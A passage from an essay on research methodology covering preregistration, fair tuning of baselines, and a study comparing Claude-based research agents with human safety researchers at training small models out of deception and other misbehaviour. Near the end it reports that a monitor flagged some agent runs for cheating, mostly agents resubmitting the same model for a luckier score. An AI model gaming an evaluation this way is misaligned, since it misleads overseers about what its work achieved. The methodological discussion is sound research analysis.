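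A similar contest for steering would need far less compute than AlgoPerf, since it could use existing SAEs. Each method's supporters would submit their own recipe and search space, and the organisers would draw the test concepts after entries were final. In the disputes over SAE probing and steering, by contrast, each team designed its own test.

*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require preregistration and argues that they should. Some researchers do it anyway. For *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the researchers froze the plan of their third study on 26 October 2026, together with a digital fingerprint of every script, and the analysis stops if a script no longer matches its fingerprint. They also decided in advance that if no case met the study's premise, they would report that as a result.

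They disclose two weaknesses. Only their private repository records when they froze the plan, so outsiders can't confirm the date. They also wrote the plan after seeing the results of two earlier studies, so they knew which pattern to expect. A public registry would fix the first problem. The second is common in disputes over failed methods, because people usually plan the decisive experiment after disagreeing about the first results. Having an opponent help write the plan guards against this second problem better than a timestamp does.

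### Did the baselines get the same search?

AI agents can now run alignment experiments with so little human effort that lack of researcher time is becoming a poor excuse for a badly tuned method. They also make it easy to tune one method much more thoroughly than the one it is compared with. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs.

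They fixed many of the rules in advance. Every method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Before each run, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it could not change once it saw the result. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks whose test questions the agents never saw. If $s_b$ is the model's score on benchmark $b$ and $s_b^0$ its score before training, the overall score on $k$ benchmarks was

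$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{k}\frac{s_b-s_b^0}{1-s_b^0}\right)^{1/k},$$

or zero if any benchmark failed to improve. A method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and could see their scores between attempts. The humans submitted 30 ideas in total, about four per problem, and could not revise them.

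Under those conditions, the agents would have an advantage by chance alone. If every method were equally good and the scores varied only through noise, the best of 150 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of four about 1.0. The scoring rule also put anyone who couldn't revise at a disadvantage. An idea that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks but did nothing on a third would score zero, and its inventor had no chance to repair it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

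Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison, and one of their examples shows why. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both worked by training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. They differed mainly in their refinements. The human proposal described its learning rate and other settings as "starting values to tune", but nobody outside the training pipeline was able to tune them.

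Another part of the experiment gave human ideas a fairer chance. In 30 runs, the agents implemented a human idea as written, filling in any missing details, and then tried to improve it. In 30 others, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that much of the agents' original advantage came from the extra search. Some human ideas may still have been worse than the agents' own, because the agents could abandon an idea after trying it fairly.

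*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, since researchers can keep trying configurations until one works, and readers of the final paper can't see the failures. Some people have argued instead that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. The paper proposes a template in which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

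In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Writing a paper before each run can't remove the luck, so the winning method still needs a fresh test. Chen and colleagues ran such a test on conversations they hadn't used to select the methods, and the chosen methods still beat the untrained models on almost every problem.

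The same agents could tune a neglected baseline. At roughly four dollars an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about 960 dollars, plus the GPU time. A team that reports a failed method could have agents tune it for as many trials as the rival method received, within a search space approved by the failed method's defenders. The team would also have to specify which parts of the method the agents must leave alone, because an agent free to change anything may raise the score by replacing the idea, much as the slow warmup turned AdEMAMix back into AdamW.
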